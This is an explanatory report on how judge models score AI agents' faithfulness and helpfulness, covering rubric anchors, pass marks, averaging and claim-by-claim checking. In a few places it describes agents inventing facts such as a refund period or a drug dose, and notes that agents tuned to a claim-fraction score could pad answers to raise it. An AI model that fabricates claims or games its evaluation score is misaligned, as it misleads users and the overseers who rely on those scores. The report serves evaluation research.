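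The agent's own earlier replies can also make an invented claim look supported. If the agent invents a 90-day return period in one turn and repeats it in the next, the first answer should fail, but a judge that accepts all prior messages as evidence could pass the second because the history now contains the claim. It could also pass every later answer that relies on that claim.

Models do repeat their mistakes in this way. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies within 150 real chatbot conversations, with the earlier replies left in its context. A judge model flagged 27 of the new replies, just under 4%, for repeating a false fact from an earlier reply or treating it as true. Including other unwanted carryovers, such as old code or a task that the user had since changed, raised the share to 14.3%. The researchers checked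 only some of the judge's verdicts by hand.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had the model answer again. None of the 27 cases recurred. For false facts, this doesn't prove much, because the judge was looking for facts repeated from earlier replies and the replacement text had removed them. But the original 27 cases would be hard for a faithfulness judge to catch, because it would have found apparent support for each of them in the history.

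Hiding the agent's earlier replies from the judge would solve this but make many conversations unintelligible. In one conversation in the study, the user asks for citations and later complains that "the second one is not working", which makes sense only if the judge can see the reply that listed them. So the judge needs the earlier replies, even if it shouldn't accept them as proof.

Checking for consistency doesn't help here, although Strands Agents lists consistency across turns among the uses of its faithfulness judge. An agent that repeats the invented 90 days is consistent. If it instead looks up the policy and says, "Sorry, it's 30 days, not 90", it contradicts its earlier message, which gives a judge that weighs all messages equally some reason to mark down the correct answer.

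Tool results are usually the best evidence in the history, but they can conflict. Suppose the agent searches for flights at 9:00 and finds a fare of $240, then searches again at 9:20 and finds the same flight for $310. An answer that gives either price agrees with one result and contradicts the other. The natural rule is that the newer result replaces the older one, but the rubric has to include this rule, and the judge has to be able to see when each search took place. The rule fails if the two tools draw on different databases and the newer result comes from the outdated one. The agent would then do better to report both prices and say where each came from.

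### Rules about which sources count

Researchers dealt with part of this problem before judge models existed. The 2019 dataset Wizard of Wikipedia consists of conversations between an "apprentice" and a "wizard" who can consult Wikipedia. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) points out that many of the wizards' replies mix evidence from Wikipedia with small talk, opinions and the wizard's own knowledge. A model trained on these replies learns to do the same.

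*FaithDial* (2022) is a corrected version of that dataset. Crowd workers rewrote the wizard's unsupported replies, and the result has 50,761 turns in 5,649 conversations, according to Hugging Face's *A Faithful Benchmark for Information-Seeking Dialogue*, the page from which people download it. Its definition of faithfulness keeps the dialogue history $\mathcal{H}$ apart from the knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, which is the set of facts that the bot receives for the turn. A reply $u_n$ is faithful with respect to $\mathcal{K}$ if at least one of these facts, or several of them together, entail it:

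$$\exists\, \Gamma \subseteq \mathcal{K},\ \Gamma \neq \varnothing : \ \Gamma \models u_n$$

The symbol $\models$ means that if everything in $\Gamma$ is true, then $u_n$ must also be true. The history helps the bot work out what the user is asking, but it can't support an answer because it isn't part of the condition. A user's mistake can't justify a reply, and neither can something the bot made up earlier.

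This rule suits a bot that only passes on facts from an encyclopedia, but it is too strict for an agent that has to act on what the user tells it. For example, the answer "You asked for an aisle seat, so I've left out flights without one" draws on the user's message, which isn't in $\mathcal{K}$ unless someone adds it.

A more recent definition narrows the source further, to the output of a tool. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat interface that explains why a predictive model made a decision. The interface calls tools that compute explanations, then puts the results into words. Its "response-to-tool faithfulness" is the extent to which a reply preserves the information in the tool's output without adding unsupported claims. On two small datasets with 71 questions in total, over 91% of replies were faithful by this standard. A judge model agreed with the human annotator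 about 90% of the time, but a judge that called every reply faithful would have done about as well.

Using a single tool output as the source makes it clear what the judge should compare with the reply, but the definition covers only replies that report a tool's result. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that a reply can be faithful to an incomplete or misleading output. In their case, an explanation can also be unfaithful to the predictive model it is supposed to explain, and their score doesn't measure this second kind of faithfulness.

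The most detailed rule for agents comes from Arize, which makes the evaluation toolkit Phoenix. In Arize's *Hallucination*, the judge treats user messages, tool results and retrieved content as authoritative. It also receives the agent's earlier replies but doesn't count them as independent evidence. In the documentation's example, a lookup tool returns a refund period of 30 days from delivery, and the agent tells the user this. The user then asks, "And for electronics?" The agent says 90 days, and the judge labels this "hallucinated". If the agent repeated the 90 days in its next reply, that should fail too, because no tool or user provided the number.

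The rule depends on role labels in the judge's input. Arize warns developers to keep a label on every turn, because without labels the judge can't distinguish a tool result from something the assistant made up. The rule also doesn't help with the nonrefundable ticket, because user messages count as authoritative.

The names of these metrics can mislead anyone comparing them. Phoenix has a separate judge called "faithfulness", which Arize's *Faithfulness* describes as checking a single answer against a single block of context. Strands' faithfulness metric is closer to Phoenix's hallucination metric, which uses a reversed scale where 1.0 is the worst score and 0.0 the best.

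### How much inference is allowed?

Most useful answers do more than repeat their source. Suppose a tool returns a flight that leaves Seattle at 8:00 and lands in New York at 16:30, local time. The agent could say the flight takes five and a half hours, which follows from the times and the three-hour time difference. It could say the user will arrive in time for dinner, which depends on when they eat. Or it could tell them to leave home by six, which assumes they live near the airport.

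Vendors draw the line in different places:

- Maxim AI's *Faithfulness* describes a judge that looks for contradictions. All three statements would probably pass, because the search result doesn't conflict with any of them.
- Bedrock's retrieval prompt accepts whatever follows easily by common sense. The flight time should pass and dinner probably would, while leaving by six is doubtful.
- Arize requires that a claim restate the conversation or follow necessarily from it, but allows ordinary general knowledge that doesn't contradict it. The flight time passes, and the advice to leave by six should fail.
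- DataRobot has a benchmark that deliberately scores a true answer as a hallucination if the supplied passage doesn't support it. Applied strictly, this could rule out even the flight time, because the time difference isn't in the search result.

LayerLens accepts an inference if an expert in the field would regard it as entailed by the context. This is probably close to what most developers want, but it doesn't remove the disagreement, because a travel agent and a lawyer would draw different conclusions from the same fare conditions.

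The Strands documentation describes cases where the judge is too strict and marks reasonable inferences as unfaithful. It advises developers to review the judge's instructions and consider whether their agent is supposed to make such inferences. An agent that recommends things nearly always needs to make them. For example, "Take the 8:00 flight, because the connection on the cheaper one is too tight" is an inference, and it is the kind of advice the user wants from the agent.

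### Questions with no source

The sample code for the Strands faithfulness judge includes the test question "What is the capital of France?" The question is the first message in its conversation, and the sample agent has no search tool, so when the agent answers "Paris", nothing in the history supports the answer.

A judge that strictly requires support from the history would fail this answer. Under Bedrock's general prompt it is fully faithful, and Arize's conversation-level judge would accept it as general knowledge. Arize uses the same question to illustrate its other judge, but supplies a sentence that names Paris as the capital. It warns that this judge isn't designed for general knowledge.

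The better solution is not to score such turns for faithfulness. AWS does this when it scores how well an answer follows instructions. Its Sonnet 4.0 prompt for that metric has a "Not applicable" label for requests without explicit instructions, and the software then produces no score. The faithfulness scales in Bedrock, Strands and Phoenix have no such label, so every turn gets a score, even when there is nothing to be faithful to.

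This can have a large effect on an agent's average. Let $q$ be the share of turns with no source, $s$ the average score on the other turns, and $c$ the score that the judge gives when there is no source:

$$\bar{F} = (1 - q)\,s + q\,c$$

If 40% of an agent's turns have no source and it averages 0.9 on the rest, its overall score is 0.94 if the judge gives the turns without a source full marks and 0.54 if it gives them zero. An agent could also appear to improve from one month to the next because users asked fewer general questions.

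### What a faithfulness score leaves out

A faithful answer can still be false or omit something important. If the tool returns a fare of $240 with the note "non-refundable" and the agent reports only the price, the history supports every word of the answer. Bedrock's retrieval prompt has the judge ignore missing information, but a judge that only checks the statements in an answer would miss the omission even without that instruction. *SIMXAI* tests whether the tool's output supports the reply, which doesn't catch omissions, even though its definition mentions preserving the information in that output.

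Agents also make statements about their own actions, such as "I've booked the 8:00 flight". Bedrock's retrieval prompt gives the judge only passages for checking such a statement. A Strands judge receives the tool calls, so it may detect that the agent never called the booking tool. If the log shows a call that returned "confirmed", the statement is supported, even if the airline's system then failed to save the booking. If the agent booked the wrong day and accurately reports which day it booked, the answer is still faithful.

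Phoenix leaves much of this to other judges. According to Arize, one checks whether the agent completed each request or merely acknowledged it, and another checks whether the agent handled a tool's result correctly. Somebody has to look in the booking system to confirm that a booking exists. Strands Agents' *Multimodal faithfulness evaluator*, which compares answers with an image, has an option that adds the state of the agent's environment to the judge's input so that the judge can assess such side effects. The option is off by default.

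## How are the points on the scale defined, and how much do the definitions matter?

An anchor is anything that defines one point on a rating scale. Published rubrics use four kinds: bare labels, descriptions, proportions and scored examples. Many rubrics combine them.

### Four kinds of anchor

In the helpfulness prompt that AWS publishes for Claude Sonnet 4.0, the judge picks one of seven phrases, from "not helpful at all" to "above and beyond". The prompt doesn't define these phrases or explain how "somewhat helpful" differs from "very helpful", so the judge has to go by what the words usually mean, which it learned in training.

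AWS's readability prompt describes each label. "Fair readability" means that an average reader would need some time to process the text, and "good readability" means that one quick reading is enough. The judge can check a text against these descriptions, but they can be hard to write. The developers of Salamandra, a family of language models, described every point on their scales so that they would know what a score meant. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), some criteria couldn't be divided into five levels that even experts could apply accurately, so the team switched those to a two-point scale.

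Bedrock's faithfulness prompts use proportions, such as "approximately half is faithful". These are less exact than they look, because the judge still has to decide what to take half of. (The next section covers a separate method, counting the claims one by one.) Proportions can also leave gaps between the points on a scale. On AWS's relevance scale, "somewhat" means that roughly half of the answer is relevant and "mostly" means that an overwhelming amount is, so an answer that is 70% relevant fits neither.

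A scored example shows the judge an answer and its rating. For a toxicity scale from 1 to 7, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave their judges a harmless sentence about rain, a sneer at slow and polite Southerners with a score of 4, and outright hate speech with a score of 7. The judge model can also produce the scores itself. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), it scores another answer from the same category, and the researchers put that answer and its score into the prompt. This could make the judge more consistent, but if the judge is too generous, the example's score will be too high.

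The Strands developer documentation also has examples with scores, including the four password replies, but it doesn't specify whether the judge model is given them.

### From labels to numbers

If a scale has $K$ labels in order, numbered from $k = 0$ for the worst to $K - 1$ for the best, the usual conversion from label to score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{k}{K-1}$$

The values in Strands Agents follow this formula. AWS lists whole numbers, such as 0 to 6 for helpfulness, and then normalizes them, which presumably means the same calculation. On that assumption, the helpfulness labels have these values:

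| Label | Description in Strands, shortened | Seven levels (Strands, Bedrock general) | Six levels (Bedrock retrieval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not helpful at all | Completely unhelpful or counterproductive | 0 | 0 |
| Very unhelpful | Minimal or misleading value | 0.167 | 0.2 |
| Somewhat unhelpful | Has issues that limit its helpfulness | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| Neutral/Mixed, or "neither helpful nor unhelpful" in Bedrock | Adequate but not particularly helpful | 0.5 | No such label |
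| Somewhat helpful | Useful, addresses the query | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| Very helpful | Highly useful and well crafted | 0.833 | 0.8 |
| Above and beyond | Exceptional value | 1 | 1 |

AWS publishes the six-level scale for Claude Opus 4.5 to use when judging systems that look up documents. An agent whose answers are all "somewhat helpful" would average 0.667 on one scale and 0.6 on the other. A developer who switched prompts could easily mistake the difference for a decline in quality.

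The six-level scale also has no midpoint, so the judge has to rate a merely adequate answer either "somewhat unhelpful" (0.4) or "somewhat helpful" (0.6). If the developer counts 0.5 or more as a pass, that rating decides whether the answer passes.

The order of the two lowest labels is debatable. To many people, "very unhelpful" sounds worse than "not helpful at all", because a reply that sends someone to the wrong airport does more harm than one that says nothing useful. Strands describes the lowest level as "counterproductive" and the one above it as "misleading", but a misleading reply is usually counterproductive too, so the descriptions don't settle the order.

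The two faithfulness scales share their numbers but not their anchors:

| Score | Label in Strands | Description in Strands, shortened | Label in Bedrock's general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not At All | Significant fabrications or unsupported claims | None is faithful |
| 0.25 | Not Generally | Mostly unfaithful, some grounded elements | Some is faithful |
| 0.5 | Neutral/Mixed | Both faithful and unfaithful elements | Approximately half is faithful |
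| 0.75 | Generally Yes | Mostly faithful, minor issues | Most is faithful |
| 1 | Completely Yes | Completely grounded in the history | All is faithful |

Suppose an agent makes ten statements about a booking. Nine match the tool results, and the tenth is an invented promise of a full refund. Bedrock's scale gives this reply 0.75 because most of it is faithful. On Strands' scale, it could score 0 for containing a significant fabrication, 0.5 for having both faithful and unfaithful elements, or 0.75 for being mostly faithful, if the judge considers the refund a minor issue. Strands' descriptions mix the number of errors with their seriousness, so the judge has to decide which matters more. Bedrock's scale avoids this problem by ignoring seriousness, so the invented refund counts no more than a wrong seat color would.

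A tie-breaking rule would help with ambiguous cases. The scoring sheet for human raters in *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that agents show in their actions, has them assign the lower defensible score. Under that rule, the reply with the invented refund would score 0.

### What does it take to pass?

In Strands, a score of 0.5 is enough to pass either judge. This seems reasonable for helpfulness, where it lets an adequate reply pass, but for faithfulness it lets a partly fabricated reply pass. In the Python example from Strands Agents, the reply that adds an unsupported claim about speed scores 0.5 and passes. An agent with a 95% pass rate for faithfulness could therefore have invented something in nearly every reply.

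Other judges are stricter. The one that compares answers with an image, also from Strands Agents, has only two levels and fails an answer for a single hallucination. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 and accepts answers that score at least 4.0, where the "very good" band begins. This is equivalent to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Strands helpfulness scale, a pass mark of 0.8 would admit only "very helpful" and "above and beyond" replies. On its faithfulness scale, it would admit only completely faithful ones.

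Changing the pass mark affects the results only if it crosses one of the scale's levels, so on a scale with few levels most changes have no effect. No faithfulness score lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so pass marks of 0.51, 0.6 and 0.75 all give the same results. Small differences between scales can also matter, since a helpfulness pass mark of 0.65 would pass "somewhat helpful" replies on the seven-level scale but fail them on the six-level one. A developer can use human ratings to choose a better pass mark, as a later section explains.

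The midpoint can also mean that the judge couldn't decide. In AWS's prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.0, "Neutral/Mixed" on the completeness scale covers answers with about half of the necessary information, but also cases where the right amount is unclear. On the coherence scale, it means the judge can't tell whether the reasoning is correct. With a pass mark of 0.5, all of these answers would pass. A similar problem could arise with the faithfulness scale in Strands when a reply makes no claims. "Neutral" seems to fit such a reply, so the judge might well give it 0.5, the same score as a reply that is half invented.

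### What averaging assumes

Two agents can both average 0.75 for faithfulness over four replies in different ways. One might score 0.75 every time, with replies that are mostly faithful but have minor issues. The other might score 1 three times and 0 once, with three perfectly faithful replies and one that contains significant fabrications.

Most developers would not consider these agents equally good. The steady one might be fine for casual travel tips, but a single fabrication about visa rules from the other could ruin someone's trip. Their averages are equal because averaging gives every step between labels the same weight, so moving from "Not At All" to "Not Generally" raises the score as much as moving from "Generally Yes" to "Completely Yes".

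The labels only establish an order. Write $v$ for the value of "Generally Yes", and keep 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale. The two averages are then:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{steady}} = v, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{uneven}} = \frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0}{4} = 0.75$$

The agents tie only because the formula sets $v$ to 0.75. The steady agent would win if $v$ were 0.9 and lose if $v$ were 0.6. Both values keep the labels in the same order, and the rubric gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

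This problem is much older than judge models. AWS calls its scales Likert scales, after a type of survey question with ordered answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) points out that researchers often treat the distances between such answers as equal, although nothing guarantees that they are. Equal steps are somewhat easier to justify when the answers describe proportions, since half is midway between none and all. But "some" doesn't have to mean a quarter, and "most" could be anything from 51% to 99%.

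The pass rate would distinguish these two agents, at 100% for the steady one and 75% for the other. But an agent with four half-invented replies would also pass every time. Reporting how many replies received each label is safer, takes one extra line, and doesn't require the steps on the scale to be equal.

### People and models on three scales

The range of the scale also matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Mistral 7B. Each student rated every item on every scale, with about a week between sessions to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores.

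The researchers averaged the human ratings of each item, did the same for the models' ratings, and compared the two averages with an intraclass correlation. They used a version that measures absolute agreement, so a judge that is consistently too generous gets a lower score even if it ranks the items perfectly.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B: similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
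| MoralChoice: moral decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen: toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval: quality of a summary | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA: truth of an answer | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench: quality of a chatbot's answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but only slightly better than 0–100. It did worse than 0–100 on sentence similarity and worse than 0–10 on MT-Bench. With 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

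Agreement between people and models varies much more between benchmarks than between scales. MT-Bench and SummEval are the benchmarks closest to this report's subject. For MT-Bench, raters scored chatbot answers on helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity. SummEval's criteria included whether a summary was consistent with its source. Agreement on both was far below the pooled figure.

The models also disagreed with one another on these two benchmarks. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the six models as a group was 0.632 for MT-Bench and 0.573 for SummEval, compared with 0.899 and 0.930 for the people. Some of this gap may be because there were twice as many people, and averages over more raters are steadier. Individual models weren't always consistent across scales either. When Mistral 7B rated the MT-Bench answers on all three scales, the agreement between its scores was only 0.479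 after conversion to a common range.

Human and model scores can be close even when agreement is low. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between people and models on MT-Bench was 8.5% of the range, smaller than the 10.2% for sentence similarity. The MT-Bench answers were probably closer together in quality, so even small errors were enough to obscure which were better. A developer comparing two versions of an agent faces much the same problem, because the judge will often have to detect a small difference between similar answers.

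The pooled 0.853 is also an average over six models, and most developers use only one. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o alone reached 0.816 and Mistral 7B reached 0.596. Switching between these two models would matter more than any change of scale in the pooled results.

### Ten newer models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They ran each model with every combination of four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three prompts, which gave 120 judges. The base prompt gave a minimal instruction, and the short prompt added detail and three scored examples. The long prompt also described every anchor and included scoring principles, steps to follow and more examples.

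Each judge rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. At least ten people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the judges' scores to that range. They defined bias as the average difference between a judge's scores and the people's, so a judge that scores too high half the time and too low the other half can have a bias of zero.

Most of the judges did well, with bias averaging 0.11 points, ignoring its direction. But changing only the scale, with the same model and prompt, moved the bias by as much as 0.93 points, which is 15.5% of the range, or nearly one step on a seven-level helpfulness scale.

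The largest shifts came from the scale centered on zero, which raised toxicity ratings by an average of 0.31 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is because zero seems to mean "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, but a judge that takes 0 to mean "no toxicity" will give it 0, which converts to 4 out of 7. The long prompt, which explained what each number meant, reduced the problem. Excluding the centered scale, changing the scale moved the toxicity bias by 0.07 points on average and 0.29 at most.

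Jo and colleagues found the same effect with five mostly different models. It also occurs in people. In a 1991 survey experiment they cite, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when its numbers ran from −5 to 5 than when they ran from 0 to 10, although the verbal labels at the ends were the same. Respondents took a negative number to mean the opposite of a quality, not just its absence. Faithfulness, like toxicity, runs from absent to fully present, so a scale with negative numbers would suit it poorly.

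### Do detailed prompts make a judge stricter?

In a separate test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave the same models 600 difficult questions, each with an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reference answer. The judges correctly decided whether Gemini's answer was right 96.5% of the time. The researchers also measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. A judge that makes ten errors and accepts a wrong answer in eight of them has a leniency of 80%.

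Leniency was 81.3% with the base prompt and 52.4% with the long one, while accuracy hardly changed. This could suggest that the long prompt simply caught more wrong answers, but the error counts show a less favorable trade:

| Prompt | Total errors | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 406 | About 330 | About 76 |
| Long | 475 | About 249 | About 226 |

The last two columns follow from the leniency figures. The long prompt prevented about 80 false passes but added about 150 false failures, out of roughly 12,000 verdicts for each prompt. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for an agent that gives medical information, but not for one that suggests restaurants.

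The definitions are probably part of the explanation. Under the long prompt, one critical error or one missing part of a multi-part answer makes the whole response false. A judge that follows these rules will reject more answers. But the long prompt also added examples and steps, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the definitions.

The choice of model mattered even more. Leniency was 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra, although their accuracy differed by only 1.5 percentage points. Two developers using the same rubric could have judges that are about equally accurate but make opposite kinds of mistakes. These figures are less certain than they look, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of their judges agreed on it, and settled only the remaining 47 questions by hand.

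### Are finer scales better?

The two studies seem to conflict on whether finer scales work better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff got slightly better results with the finer scales, with an average error per sentence of 0.44 points on the 0–1 scale and 0.43 on the 0–100 scale, compared with 0.51 on the 1–7 scale. Li and colleagues got the best overall agreement on 0–5, the shortest of their three scales.

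Much of this conflict is only apparent, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. A judge could answer 3.7 out of 5, which is as precise as 74 out of 100, so their experiment tested the range of the numbers and not how finely the scale was divided. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did compare whole numbers from 1 to 7 with finer scales, but some of the improvement they found comes only from removing rounding error. If people's average rating of a sentence is 4.5, a judge limited to whole numbers is off by at least half a point, however good it is.

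A few more levels may still help. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, five-point scales modestly improved reliability for qualities such as naturalness and coherence, but seven-point scales brought no consistent further gain. This would favor the faithfulness scale's five levels over the helpfulness scale's seven, but only if the result carries over to these two qualities.

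Neither Li and colleagues nor Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested agents' answers on the labeled scales that Bedrock and Strands use. Most of their items were single sentences or short texts, with no tool results to check. Their rating judges also gave their ratings as numbers, while Bedrock's judges choose a worded label.

### Numbers and words

Having the judge choose a word instead of a number may be an advantage, because the numbers themselves affect judges' ratings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the wording of each anchor but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that relied only on the words would give the same rating under a different number. On a five-point scale, subtracting the reversed score from 6 makes it comparable with the original score.

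Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so the researchers also ran each judge twice on the normal scale and compared the two kinds of agreement:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

Here $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of answers that got the same score in both normal runs, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that got the same score on the normal and reversed scales. On SummEval, the open model Gemma 4 31B had an $A_{\text{repeat}}$ of 97.7% but an $A_{\text{reversed}}$ of only 80.8%, so the difference, $\Delta$, was 0.169. For GPT-5.4, $\Delta$ was 0.042. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, $\Delta$ was above zero in 34 of 35 cases.

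The numbers clearly influence the judge, and a prompt that contains only labels removes that influence. But the judges' mistakes on a scale where 1 is excellent don't prove that their normal scores are wrong, because such a scale is unusual and people would probably make mistakes on it too.

Kim and colleagues also found that reversing the numbers usually had less effect when the judge was checking a text against a source. On SummEval, the reversal affected six of the seven judges least when they scored consistency with the source, and most when they scored coherence or relevance. The researchers hypothesize that a judge's scores are more stable when it has something external to compare the text with. If they are right, poorly defined points should distort helpfulness scores more than faithfulness scores.

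### Does the wording of the anchors matter?

None of these experiments changes only the wording of the anchors. Kim and colleagues changed the numbers but kept the wording, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompt changed several things at once.

Jo and colleagues tested whether a detailed rubric makes scores less dependent on the scale. They had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length, moved scores by about 0.10 on a range from 0 to 1, and put about 20% of texts into a different third of the range. Adding a rubric barely changed these figures. But the rubric divided each quality into parts, such as aspects of toxicity, and they did not vary the definitions of the points.

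*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is not the 2023 paper with a similar title, reports that a model trained on the text of rubrics could predict judges' verdicts better than chance without seeing the answers. This might be because wording affects the verdict, but some criteria are also harder to meet than others, and the model could have learned to recognize those. The paper claims only an association.

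*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much the definitions matter, because it tests judges with rubrics that are worded differently but mean the same. Its system, RULERS, fixes the rubric in advance and requires evidence for each score. When the rubric was reworded, RULERS's scores were more stable than those of other methods. This shows how to limit the effect of rewording, but not how much the definition of any one point on the scale affects the scores.

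Developers can run the missing experiment on their own agents, because Strands Agents lets them replace the judge's instructions. They could have the same model rate the same few hundred replies twice, changing only the definition of the midpoint from "both faithful and unfaithful elements" to "approximately half is faithful". They should also repeat one of the runs unchanged, since some replies will get a different label anyway. If the new wording moves many more replies across the pass mark than the repeat does, the wording matters for that agent.

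## Is it more accurate to check claims and criteria one by one?

A judge that gives one overall rating has to find an answer's faults and decide how much they matter in one step. Two alternatives separate these tasks. Claim-level scoring, which suits faithfulness, splits the answer into individual statements and checks each one against the source. With an itemized list, which suits helpfulness, the judge answers yes/no questions written for the specific task. In both methods, ordinary code then computes the score from the judge's verdicts.

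### How the two scores work

Suppose an agent replies, "The cheapest flight leaves at 8:00, costs $240 and includes a checked bag." A language model splits this into three claims, about the time, the price and the bag. The judge looks for each of them in the conversation history. If the search result gives the time and the price but doesn't mention bags, it supports two of the three claims, and the score is 0.67. With $S$ supported claims out of $N$:

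$$F = \frac{S}{N}$$

The method became popular in 2023 with FActScore, by Sewon Min and colleagues, which split biographies written by language models into "atomic facts" and checked them against Wikipedia. RAGAS, a toolkit introduced the same year by Shahul Es and colleagues, used the same fraction for systems that look up documents, with the retrieved passages as the source. Scoring an agent's faithfulness only requires replacing the passages with the conversation history. The score comes from an actual count, unlike labels that describe proportions, such as "most is faithful".

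For an itemized list, suppose a user wants a morning flight under $300 with an aisle seat. The developer turns each requirement into a question with a weight $w_i$, and $y_i$ is again 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$H = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Scoring each question separately lets the developer set the weights and see which question the answer failed, unlike a holistic prompt. *Agent-ValueBench* weights each criterion from 1 to 5 and scores it 0, 1 or 2, so a partly met criterion earns half its weight. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It tests phone agents on vague requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", and the agent succeeds only if it meets every criterion, including the right restaurant, time and party size.

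### One invented dose

Suppose an agent looks up a painkiller's leaflet and uses it to answer a question, making 20 claims. The leaflet supports 19 of them, but the agent invented the maximum daily dose. Another agent answers a different question with a single claim, that the tablets are made in Ireland, which it also invented. Only the invented dose is likely to hurt anyone.

| How the verdicts are combined | 20 claims, invented dose | One claim, invented |
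|---|---|---|
| Supported claims divided by all claims | 0.95 | 0 |
| The dose has a weight of 5, other claims 1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| The dose has a weight of 20, other claims 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| The worst claim decides | 0 | 0 |
| Number of unsupported claims | 1 | 1 |

The plain fraction ranks the dangerous answer far above the harmless one. Weighting claims by severity helps. But with a pass threshold of 0.5, the answer fails only if the dose claim weighs more than the other 19 claims combined, and in an answer with 40 claims it would need about twice that weight. A person or another model also has to decide how severe an error in each claim would be.

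The worst-claim rule avoids this arithmetic. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) gives it in logical form, where the answer's verdict $V$ is true only if every claim's verdict is:

$$V = v_1 \wedge v_2 \wedge \dots \wedge v_N$$

Requiring every claim to pass makes the result sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a perfectly faithful answer with 20 claims passes only $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of the time. A reasonable compromise is to apply the rule only to claims that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as doses, prices and cancellation terms, and to report the fraction of the other claims that are supported.

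The usual argument for checking claims separately is that a judge that looks at the whole answer can miss an isolated hallucination surrounded by correct content. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) also makes this argument, and it is a good one. But averaging the verdicts hides the hallucination again, so the list of unsupported claims is often more useful than the average score.

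### What can go wrong in the splitting

The number of claims in an answer depends on how the answer is split. "She won a medal at the 1986 European Championships" could be one claim, or three about the medal, the event and the year. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method. If each biography contained one invented fact, the difference in splitting alone would move the score from 0.95 to 0.97.

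Splitting too little is also a problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a statement with several parts was not split, the checking model tended to accept it on partial evidence. For example, the model might accept "Take up to 600 mg every six hours with food" because the leaflet mentions food and the six-hour interval, even if it doesn't support the dose.

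If the splitter makes claims too small, they lose their context. The judge can't check "It is safe during pregnancy" without knowing which drug "it" is. But *DnDScore* (2024) notes that adding the context back to every claim can lead the judge to verify the same context repeatedly, which inflates the score. The paper's solution is to show the judge both the bare claim and a version with context, so that the judge knows which part to check.

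The splitter can also leave out claims or add ones the answer never made, as *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out. If it leaves out the dose, the painkiller answer gets a perfect score. A language model may also correct an error while rewording a claim, which is why *Decomposed Entailment* has the splitter copy claims word for word.

Padding an answer can raise its score even if the splitter is perfect. If the agent adds 20 easy facts from the leaflet, such as the color of the tablets, the score of the answer with the invented dose rises from 0.95 to 0.975. The one-sentence answer's score would rise from 0 to 0.9 if the answer also repeated nine details from the user's own message. Developers who tune an agent to maximize this score could end up with longer answers that contain just as many invented claims.

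### Itemized and overall judgments of the same answers

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares four ways of judging the same answers with the same models. The judge had to label a candidate answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported, given the question and a reference answer. It split the candidate into claims, rated the candidate as a whole, split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the candidate, or split both answers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 chose the right label on 400 answers per dataset. Half of the answers were correct, and the column headings describe the other half.

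| Method | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Answers with half the content missing (ASQA) | Lists with half the entries missing (QAMPARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| Rate as a whole | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| Split the reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Split both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% |

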